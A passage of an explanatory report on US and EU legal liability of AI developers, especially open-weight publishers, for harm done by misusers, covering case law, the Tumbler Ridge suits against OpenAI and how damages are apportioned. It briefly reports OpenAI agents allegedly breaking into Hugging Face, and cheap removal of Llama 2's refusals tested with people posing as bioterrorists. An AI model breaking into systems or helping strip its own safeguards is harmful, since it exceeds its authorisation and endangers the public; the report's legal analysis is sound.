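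The reasoning in *Cox* could still influence injury claims that accuse a developer of helping a criminal. Sotomayor's narrower opinion relied on *Taamneh*, so all nine justices required some form of intent, and none thought general knowledge of misuse was enough. But a victim can also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, and neither *Taamneh* nor *Cox* decided a negligence claim.

### Section 230 and the authorship of a model's output

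Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, gives online services a separate defense against liability for what other people post. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided that information. Facebook, for example, can normally use this defense if one user defames another.

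The last requirement is the main difficulty for AI companies, because a model composes new text in response to a user's request. If the company counts as a creator of that text, the defense fails. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, thinks it does not cover chatbots' output, according to Reason. The opposing argument is that the user supplies the request and the unlawful purpose, and the model is a neutral tool. The Supreme Court declined to clarify Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion to *Taamneh*, because the underlying claim failed anyway.

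Two decisions by the same federal judge on March 24, 2026 show that Section 230 protection may depend heavily on who wrote the text. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording but that it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claim.

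Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe *Bouck* as the first decision of its kind in the Ninth Circuit. But in June the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' case because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, federal securities law barred their state-law claims, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Even a company that qualifies for immunity may have to spend more on its defense. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, as Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

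A developer of open weights has further problems with this defense. When a misuser runs the model on a home computer, the developer may not be providing an interactive service. A victim can also complain about the decision to publish the weights, which are the developer's own product no matter who counts as the author of a particular answer. But the developer of a downloaded model has a better argument that it did not write the harmful text, especially if someone else altered the model first. A website that hosts models probably has a stronger claim to immunity than their developers, since the files come from other people.

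### Financial code that its authors could not control

Two cryptocurrency disputes involve software that its developers had published and could not fully control. Uniswap lets people trade digital tokens through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Investors who had lost money on fraudulent tokens could not identify the issuers, so in 2022 they sued the company behind Uniswap and its founder, Hayden Adams.

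Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed investors' federal claims in *Risley v. Uniswap* in 2023. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the author of a smart contract liable for another person's misuse of the platform, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the securities claims in February 2025. The investors then brought state-law claims, including aiding and abetting fraud. They alleged that more than 98% of the tokens traded through Uniswap's interface were scams and that the company had collected over $100 million in fees from fraud (CryptoSlate, 2026). Failla dismissed those claims too, on March 2, 2026, and barred the investors from refiling them. She found that they had not adequately alleged that the defendants actually knew of the frauds or substantially assisted them (Perkins Coie, *New York District Court Dismisses Scam Token State Law Claims Against Creators*).

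*Risley* is useful evidence because it applied reasoning like that in *Taamneh* to state law. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) also draws this parallel. But *Risley* is a trial court's decision about financial fraud, and a court might be less willing to leave victims uncompensated after an attack that killed people.

The Tornado Cash litigation is less reassuring for software authors. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. The US Treasury sanctioned it, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that smart contracts nobody can change are not property that the Treasury can sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

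Prosecutors nevertheless pursued one of the developers, Roman Storm. In 2025 a jury convicted him on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm asked Failla, who is also the judge in his case, to overturn the conviction, arguing that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist it. In August 2026 she had not yet ruled on that request when she postponed his retrial on the other charges to April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). A criminal case does not determine when victims can claim damages, but Storm's conviction shows that a developer can win the argument about unchangeable code and still face punishment under a statute that regulates a particular activity, here transmitting money.

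### An intent test applied to published weights

Under an intent test, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model and does not encourage misuse is nearly immune from contributory claims. Such a model has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to crime, and general knowledge that some users will be criminals does not prove inducement. If a misuser with $1 million causes $100 million in harm, victims whose only claim against the developer is that it contributed to the crime collect at most $1 million, even if the developer expected crimes of that kind. The developer also gains almost nothing under this test by spending more on misuse resistance, because safeguards at most help to show that it did not want the misuse.

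Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to write fraudulent emails and advertises it to criminals may satisfy both tests in *Cox*. A version without safeguards is a harder case if its publisher says nothing about crime, because it also has lawful uses, such as writing software or fiction. The NVIDIA ruling suggests that a court might examine an added component separately, so a developer could face a claim over an attack script that it published alongside a general-purpose model. Someone who modifies a model will often be more exposed to liability than its original developer, but may be anonymous or unable to pay.

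Like the law of negligent entrustment, an intent test can favour companies that avoid learning about risks. If a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, a victim could use the records to argue that it expected the harm. The doctrine of willful blindness partly solves this problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company cannot plead ignorance if it believed wrongdoing was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that skips testing only to save money would probably escape this rule, because the Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

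Defenders of the intent test can reply that a knowledge test discourages investigation more, because if knowledge alone creates liability, each worrying result adds to the developer's legal risk. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, a developer can test its model, publish the results and warn users without becoming liable for what it has learned. This is a good answer to the claim that the intent test penalises investigation, but the rule still gives developers no reason to pay for testing, which is close to Sotomayor's complaint about internet providers. Negligence law can provide a reason, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have discovered before publishing the weights.

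## Where a developer that publishes weights stands under current law

No American court appears to have decided whether a developer owes damages when a misuser injures someone with its open-weight model. Anyone predicting the outcome has to work from general negligence law, a few rulings on chatbots and other software, and a group of early-stage suits against OpenAI. European law is more definite because a new product liability directive covers software that reaches the market from December 9, 2026.

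### Whether the developer owes strangers any care

Under American negligence law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care, even if the harm would result from someone else's crime. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) applies this rule to AI developers. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, as New York's highest court did for gun makers in *Hamilton*, and often do so for ordinary commerce. A car dealer, for instance, has no duty to check that its customers hold a driving licence. But Florida's highest court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it.

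Published weights fall somewhere between the car and the anthrax. Most people download them for lawful purposes, which favours the developer, but the comparison with anthrax becomes more persuasive as models become more useful to attackers. Ramakrishnan also argues that developers must take care to prevent the theft of dangerous weights. If so, it is hard to see why a developer should owe no care when it gives the same file to everyone. The best answer is that publication, unlike theft, benefits many people. However, that is mainly an argument that publishing was reasonable, a question that a judge could leave to a jury.

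Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should arise only from specific applications built for customers' needs, not from the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse, but he does not want them to pay for all misuse either. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the funds. He thinks the developer should not have to pay merely because releasing the model made the theft possible. Such open-ended risks are hard to insure, and a general-purpose model brings society benefits that its developer cannot charge for. He accepts that courts may often have to narrow the duty of care for these reasons.

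A narrower duty would probably still cover severe and widely recognised dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but not most everyday fraud. Strict liability is less likely, because courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting but have generally refused to impose it on people who only sell or distribute dangerous things.

### Whether a model is a product

A victim might also claim that the model was a defective product. American courts disagree about whether software can be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product and let the claim proceed. A Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about the Lyft ride-hailing app. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, although it allowed negligence claims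 against them.

*Garcia* may never reach an appeals court, because the parties were in settlement talks by April 2026. It also concerned a finished service that people used through the company's own app. Weights are a file that somebody else has to run, so a court could find them less like a product. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single category will suit all AI harms. They would let courts use negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the application and the injury.

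Whether a claim is brought as product liability or negligence may matter less in misuse cases than it first seems. In product liability cases, many states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which Ramakrishnan considers close to a negligence test. Under either theory, a victim would need to point to a safer way of building or releasing the model.

### Foreseeable misuse, crimes and alterations

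A developer that publishes weights today can hardly argue that it did not expect people to remove the model's safeguards, because developers have known for years that this happens. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that versions of Meta's Llama 2 that no longer refused harmful requests appeared within two days of its release in 2023. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model would cost an individual $3 million to $6 million in rented computing, while creating one uncensored version had cost $200.

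It is harder to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular crime. Ramakrishnan notes that a general-purpose model has far more varied possible uses than a model built for one task. He also thinks a developer should not always be liable for a modifier's mistakes. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is harmed, he would hold the original developer liable only if it had reason to distrust the university.

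Unlike the university's mistake, removing safeguards gives users access to abilities the model already had. Gopal and colleagues tested this by asking 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and question both the original Llama 2 and an uncensored version. The original refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the uncensored version usually tried to help. The researchers had also trained the uncensored version on virology papers, but this did not make it appreciably more capable. A victim could use results like these to argue that the danger came from the developer's model rather than the alteration.

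The same experiment shows why causation is hard to prove. No participant obtained everything they needed in the one to three hours they had, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that published sources already contained enough information to plan several routes. A developer could therefore argue that the misuser would have succeeded without its model, or would have used a competitor's. This argument may be weaker now because models have improved greatly since 2023, but a victim would still have to answer it.

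The misuser's crime does not automatically protect the developer from liability, any more than an intruder's crime protects a landlord who left the lobby lock broken. California law also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, which could matter in a suit over OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Under that law, a developer can still argue that a human misuser was to blame.

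Victims must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, victims must show that the test would have led it to change or withhold the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims and favours strict liability partly for that reason. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where a negligent act had increased the risk of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. A victim with internal documents showing that a developer ignored clear warnings might therefore succeed despite weak evidence of causation.

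### Whether it matters that the weights were free

Product liability usually requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, which can include giving a product away to promote another part of a business. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably covers a developer that publishes weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly doesn't cover one with no such motive. Moonshot sells hosted access to models whose weights it publishes, so it could face product liability claims that a university releasing an identical file would not. Both would remain subject to negligence law.

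In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces some people's assumption that open-source developers are immune from negligence claims as well to charitable immunity, a doctrine that once protected hospitals and other charities from lawsuits because of the good they did. Most American states abandoned the doctrine during the twentieth century. A careless nurse can injure a patient as badly in a charity hospital as in a private one, and both hospitals can train their staff. Choi argues that the public benefits of donated code and models likewise do not outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care.

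Choi (2025) argues in *Tainted Source Code* that donated food and blood are a closer comparison. Judges gave donors no special protection, but legislatures later created limited safe harbors. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. This history suggests that legislatures should decide whether to protect open-weight developers, and on what conditions. The comparison is less helpful on causation, because tainted food injures the person who eats it, whereas a misused model injures someone through another person's crime. A judge could therefore accept Choi's argument about charity and still dismiss a case against a developer on causation grounds.

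Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes special treatment for open-source AI. He is a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes models. Much of his paper concerns copyright, privacy and the environment, but he applies the same principle to negligence. He would protect only nonprofits whose main purpose is scientific research, and only if they prohibit commercial use, require anyone who shares a modified version to keep the same licence terms, and limit access to verified researchers. No open-weight release would meet the last condition, because anyone can download the weights.

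Supporters of more lenient treatment point out that an open-weight developer cannot see who is using its model or stop them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that developers of capable open models could face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply, partly because closed-model companies largely set the emerging standards of care. This concern is reasonable because courts consider industry practice when they decide what counts as reasonable care. If monitoring users becomes standard practice, every open-weight release will fall short of that standard.

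In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat the same lack of control as a disadvantage for the public. They write that once a model is released, it is difficult to enforce its terms of use or identify one party to hold accountable, so companies can distance themselves from misuse. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a court judges the developer only on what it did before release, when it could still test the model or provide access another way.

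### The Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI

The largest group of lawsuits over violence by a chatbot user concerns a hosted service. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

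In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the complaints. Staff debated whether to alert the police, but the company closed the account without doing so. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

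The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, sued in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The families claimed that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter and that its GPT-4o model was defective because it reinforced users' violent thoughts instead of challenging them, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). They also accused the company of aiding and abetting the shooting.

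People who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints on September 2 (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). They alleged that public relations officials had overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province also sued in October.

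OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada. In September it argued that the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, beyond the California court's power to compel, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It also argued that local courts are best placed to assess the province's law, police, schools and mental health services, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

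In another motion, which became public on December 7, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It denies having a duty like the one California law can impose on psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

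On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal all the conversations quoted in the court papers (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). News reports up to December 8 mention no ruling on moving the cases or on the duty to warn. If the cases go to Canada, they may produce no American precedent on negligence or defective design.

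In a similar Florida suit, a widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI responds that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense, which the widow disputes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that he sees the Tumbler Ridge cases as a free speech issue too and rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products.

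If Van Rootselaar had used an open-weight model on her own computer, its developer would have had no account to flag or close and no conversations to review. The claims that it should have warned the police and that it aided and abetted her would both fail, unless the developer knew about her in some other way. The defective design claim could survive, because a model can encourage violence wherever it runs. But the only chat logs would be on her computer, if she had kept them. Without them, her victims would struggle to prove what the model told her, and the developer could not count the model's refusals the way OpenAI has.

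The Tumbler Ridge cases could therefore affect open-weight developers differently depending on which claims succeed. If the plaintiffs win only on the failure to warn, hosted services will face more liability and open-weight developers almost none, which would make publishing weights look safer. A ruling that GPT-4o was defectively designed would suggest that both kinds of developer could be liable for how they design their models.

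No one appears to have sued an open-weight developer over a misuser's violence or cyberattack. Before the September filings, NPR had found more than 30 suits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT, according to Bond. Copyright owners have sued companies that publish weights, including Meta, but over training material. The lack of misuse suits is weak evidence that they would fail, because victims may never learn which model a criminal used. Without such suits, developers have no verdict or settlement from which to estimate their costs.

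### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It expressly treats software as a product, and it covers AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses revenue in a cyberattack therefore has no claim under the Directive, but a patient injured because the attack shut down a hospital might.

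Article 2 of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Many open-weight models may not qualify. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute. Most open-weight developers withhold their training code, and some restrict how people may use the model. It is also unclear whether a company acts commercially when it gives weights away to attract customers for its hosted service. A university that publishes a research model with its code under an unrestricted licence has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

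A victim must then prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court considers, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. A developer might compare its model to a kitchen knife, which is not defective just because someone can stab a person with it. A victim could reply that the public expects a model to refuse to help plan an attack, and that a safeguard anyone can remove for $200 does not meet that expectation. The Directive makes proof easier by giving victims access to evidence and allowing courts to presume a defect or causation in some circumstances, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

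Under Article 13, if the victim proves that a defect helped cause the harm, a third party's contribution, such as the misuser's, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a misuser with $1 million caused $100 million of harm that the Directive covers, the developer could owe the full amount, even if a court considered the misuser 70% at fault. The American gun statute of 2005 has almost the opposite effect, because it makes the criminal's act the sole legal cause in claims over defective design.

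Article 12 also imposes joint and several liability on the businesses responsible under the Directive, which might include the developer, a downstream modifier and a company that built the model into its own product. An ordinary misuser is not one of these businesses, so Article 13, not Article 12, makes the developer responsible for the misuser's share.

A business that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer too. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes judging whether a change is substantial by both how much computing it used and whether it created or increased a risk. The risk criterion is essential for misuse, because the $200 alteration of Llama 2 used very little computing compared with the original training but removed most of the model's refusals.

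Hacker and Holweg also suggest testing the original model to find out whether a harmful output came from it or from a later change. If the original behaves acceptably under standard conditions, they would normally attribute the fault to the modifier. The test is easy when the weights are published, since anyone can run the original. But it favours the developer when the complaint is that the model's safeguards were too easy to remove. The original Llama 2, for example, would probably have passed, because it refused most of the openly malicious requests that its uncensored version answered.

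A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It generally loses this defense if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was still within its control. A company that hosts its model keeps that control, so it may be liable for problems that arise later. A court would judge an open-weight developer mainly on the version it published.

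Victims may struggle to enforce the Directive against developers outside the EU. They can claim instead against an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, but a model that people download for free from a foreign server may have neither.

The Directive also depends on national laws, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by July, and twelve other countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. France had not started by early 2026, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*. More countries may have adopted laws since. If a country misses the deadline, victims normally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The country's existing rules, which are based on a 1985 directive that does not mention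 software, continue to apply.

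## Dividing the damages: who pays what under each rule

If a court holds a developer liable, the amount the developer owes depends on how the law divides the loss. Suppose a misuser with $1 million in assets uses an open-weight model to cause $100 million of harm, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the misuser and 30% to the developer, which can afford any award.

### Five rules applied to the same loss

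The table shows what each party pays or loses, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer pays | Misuser pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the misuser is liable | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Several liability | 30 | 1 | 69 |
| Joint and several liability | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | 30 | 1 | 69 |
| Reallocation of the share victims cannot collect | 99 | 1 | 0 |

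Only the misuser is liable if the developer owed no duty, or if a statute makes the crime the sole legal cause, as the 2005 gun statute does. If both are liable and the misuser can't pay their share, the victims lose that money under several liability, while the developer must cover it under joint and several liability. The EU's product liability directive also makes the developer cover it, for the kinds of harm the directive includes.

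Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose fault exceeds a threshold, often 50%. Under that threshold rule, a developer with 30% of the fault would pay $30 million and one with 50% would pay $50 million, but one with 51% would pay $99 million.

New York's threshold protects defendants less than it appears to in the table, because it covers only non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade...*, gives the example of a defendant one-third at fault for $100 million of damage, half of it non-economic. The defendant would owe all of the economic half and a third of the rest, or about $66.5 million. If the damage were all medical bills and lost wages, the threshold would not help, and a developer with 30% of the fault would still pay $99 million.

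Under reallocation, each party first owes its own share. If the victims cannot collect all of the misuser's share, the court reassigns the unpaid part to the developer, an arrangement known as residual liability. The developer pays the same total as under joint and several liability, but the victims must first try to collect from the misuser. If the victims were partly at fault, they would usually bear some of the reassigned loss.

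### When someone else modified the model

Now suppose another company, the downstream modifier, removed the model's safeguards and republished it, and can also pay damages. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the misuser and 15% each on the developer and the modifier. Under several liability, each company pays $15 million, and $69 million of the victims' damages still goes unpaid.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect from either company the $99 million that the misuser cannot pay. If they choose the developer, it can claim contribution from the modifier. Each company is responsible for its own $15 million and, because they are equally at fault, half of the misuser's unpaid $69 million. Each therefore pays $49.5 million. If the jury had put 20% of the fault on the developer and 10% on the modifier, the developer would have paid $66 million and the modifier $33 million.

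The choice of rule matters more when the modifier is anonymous or penniless. Under joint and several liability, the developer again pays the full $99 million. Under several liability, it may still pay only $15 million, because some states let juries assign fault to people who are not part of the lawsuit. The victims would then not recover the other $84 million. Indiana's statute, for example, requires juries to consider everyone who contributed to the harm, even those whom the victim could not have sued. Since people often republish altered models anonymously, a developer in such a state could reduce its share by blaming a modifier whom nobody can find.

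### Comparing a crime with carelessness

All these figures require a jury to compare a deliberate crime with a careless release and assign each a percentage of the fault. American courts disagree about whether juries should do this. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) found that most courts that had considered the question refused to divide fault between careless and deliberate wrongdoers, while a growing minority allowed it. Some judges thought the two kinds of wrong were too different to compare, and others thought they differed only in degree. The decisions also depended heavily on how each state's legislature had defined fault.

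The choice can determine whether a victim receives substantial compensation. In a Nebraska case that Bublick describes, a county sheriff's department did not protect a person who had reported a rape, and the rapists murdered the victim within a week. The trial judge assigned the murderers 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages and ordered the county to pay about $17,000 in all. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that division because state law did not allow it.

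Where courts let juries compare a criminal's fault with a careless party's, the jury can consider both how badly each behaved and how much each contributed to the harm. If bad behavior alone counted, the criminal would nearly always bear almost all the fault. The Indiana Supreme Court has accepted that a careless property owner can deserve a larger share than an attacker, for instance if the attack could not have happened without the owner's failure to keep the attacker out.

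Juries use this freedom in very different ways. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, an Indianapolis motel owner had hired a man without checking his criminal record and given him a master key card. The man quit after two days and kept the card, which still worked when he robbed and murdered a guest about a month later. The jury put 97% of the fault on the murderer, 2% on the owner and 1% on the guest, so the owner's share of the $2.07 million in damages was $41,400. The trial judge found this division contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order.

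In one New York case, robbers beat a man on a subway platform while the clerk on duty slept in front of a monitor showing the attack, and a train then killed the man. The jury went to the other extreme, putting 80% of the fault on the transit authority and 20% on the attackers. In *Roseboro v New York City Tr. Auth* (2004), the New York Appellate Division ordered a new trial unless the plaintiffs accepted the reverse split, which would cut the authority's share of a $500,000 award for pain and suffering from $400,000 to $100,000.

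### Making the careless party answer for the criminal's share

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts may follow or ignore. Under Section 14 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), the jury still assigns percentages of fault, but a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the original example, the victim would not have to bear the criminal's share, because the developer pays $99 million even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

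Section 14 is narrower than ordinary joint and several liability because it covers only the deliberate wrongdoer's share. If the jury assigns 15% of the fault to a penniless modifier that was careless, the developer owes its own $15 million plus the misuser's unpaid $69 million, or $84 million. The victims do not recover the modifier's $15 million.

The main argument for section 14 is that a defendant with a duty to prevent a crime should not pay less because that crime took place. A motel needs working locks because of burglars, so it seems odd to reduce the damages it owes because a burglar came in. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have used similar reasoning to stop careless defendants from shifting fault to criminals, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). Bublick warns that dividing fault with criminals may "effectively repeal" the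 duties states mean to impose. An Indiana appeals court adopted section 14 in the motel case because it would compensate victims and deter carelessness, and because a business can insure against poor security, according to masson.us' *Ind Supreme Court overturns Ind Ct App on very duty case*.

The Indiana Supreme Court rejected section 14 in the same case. The legislature had abolished joint and several liability for most injury claims, and its definition of fault expressly included intentional acts. Indiana also does not allow contribution, so under section 14 the motel owner would have paid the murderer's share with no right to recover it from him. The justices said the legislature could adopt such a rule but had not done so. They cited decisions from Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota, where courts also compare deliberate and careless wrongs and normally make each party pay only its own share.

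The objection about contribution matters little in practice when the wrongdoer has no money. The argument about the legislature's role is stronger, because section 14 would have restored part of what Indiana's legislature had abolished.

Two states have since made it easier for property owners to shift fault to criminals. In 1997, Florida's highest court had refused to let owners do this when the crime was a foreseeable result of their carelessness. A 2023 Florida statute now requires juries in such cases to consider the fault of everyone who contributed (*Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties*, Florida Senate website).

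Georgia changed its law after a gunman, who was never identified, shot James Carmichael in the parking lot of a CVS in Atlanta. In a $45 million verdict, the jury put 95% of the fault on CVS, 5% on Carmichael and none on the gunman, according to Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*. The Georgia Supreme Court said in 2023 that juries must generally give the criminal some share of the fault, but it let this verdict stand because CVS had agreed to a jury instruction that mentioned only people whose "negligence" contributed, and the jury could have concluded that the gunman acted intentionally, as BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment* explains.

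A Georgia law passed in 2025 requires a judge to order a new trial if the jury does not assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault, according to *Comprehensive Tort Reform*, a summary by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. Courts presume that a division is unreasonable if the criminal receives less fault than the property owner, according to ALFA International's *Tort Reform on the Horizon*.

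Neither statute covers software developers, so Florida's older reasoning might still apply to them. It is also uncertain whether section 14 would apply. A victim who complains that a model's safeguards were too weak arguably alleges that the developer failed to protect people from deliberate misuse. But the typical defendant under section 14 is a landlord or an employer with a recognised duty to protect particular people. A developer could reply that it owes strangers, at most, a duty not to create unreasonable risks itself.

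### The World Trade Center verdict

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which later sued fertilizer makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, also had to defend itself against lawsuits from the victims. Two terrorists had parked a van carrying a bomb on a ramp in the public garage under the towers. The explosion killed six people and injured almost 1,000. The victims argued that the Port Authority should have closed the garage to the public or inspected vehicles.

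They had unusually good evidence. In 1985 the Port Authority's own security office described the garage as an "enormous opportunity" for terrorists with a car bomb and recommended ending public parking, which would have removed 400 of the 2,000 spaces. Management refused, citing lost revenue among other reasons, although a former executive director testified that the loss would have been inconsequential. Other evidence favoured the Port Authority. A consultant's report from 1991 rated the garage 7 out of a possible 350 and the public concourse the full 350.

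In 2005 the jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the bombers. Because its share exceeded New York's threshold, the Port Authority had to pay for the whole loss, which the plaintiffs thought might reach $100 million. According to Sebok, a share below the threshold might have saved the Port Authority tens of millions of dollars.

The Port Authority called the division "bizarre", but an appeals court upheld it in *Nash v. Port Authority* (2008). The judges said the bombers were far more blameworthy, but that the jury could find the Port Authority had contributed more to the harm. They distinguished the subway case because the sleeping clerk was a junior employee who had a momentary lapse, while the Port Authority's senior managers had rejected specific warnings for years. The robbers would have attacked even if the clerk had been awake, whereas the bombers had planned around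 the open garage.

A decision to publish weights is more like the garage decision than the clerk's nap, because senior managers make it deliberately, often after testing what the model could help a criminal do. If those tests predicted the kind of attack that followed, and the company published anyway to keep up with competitors, a jury might assign it well over 30% of the fault. A developer whose staff missed a subtle flaw despite careful testing could expect a smaller share.

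The *Nash* judges also rejected an argument that AI developers are likely to make. The Port Authority wanted to show that better security would only have led the bombers to carry out a similar attack at another time or place. The judges answered that nothing suggested the bombers were ready to do so, and that the possibility of a different attack did not excuse the failure to prevent this one. A developer who says that the misuser would have turned to a rival's model would therefore need evidence, such as a copy of that model already on the misuser's computer. Even then, the argument would fail unless the rival model was good enough for the same attack.

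In *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (2011), the New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict, holding that the Port Authority had governmental immunity because deciding where to deploy its police was a discretionary government function. Judge Ciparick dissented, arguing that the Port Authority had acted as a commercial landlord. The Port Authority therefore owed nothing under the verdict, and most victims had settled before the trial. Mausler notes in *New York State's Highest Court Reverses Major Tort Award* that the majority did not consider how the jury had divided the fault. The immunity would not protect a private AI company, so the case is still useful evidence of what a jury might do.

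### The verdict against Tesla

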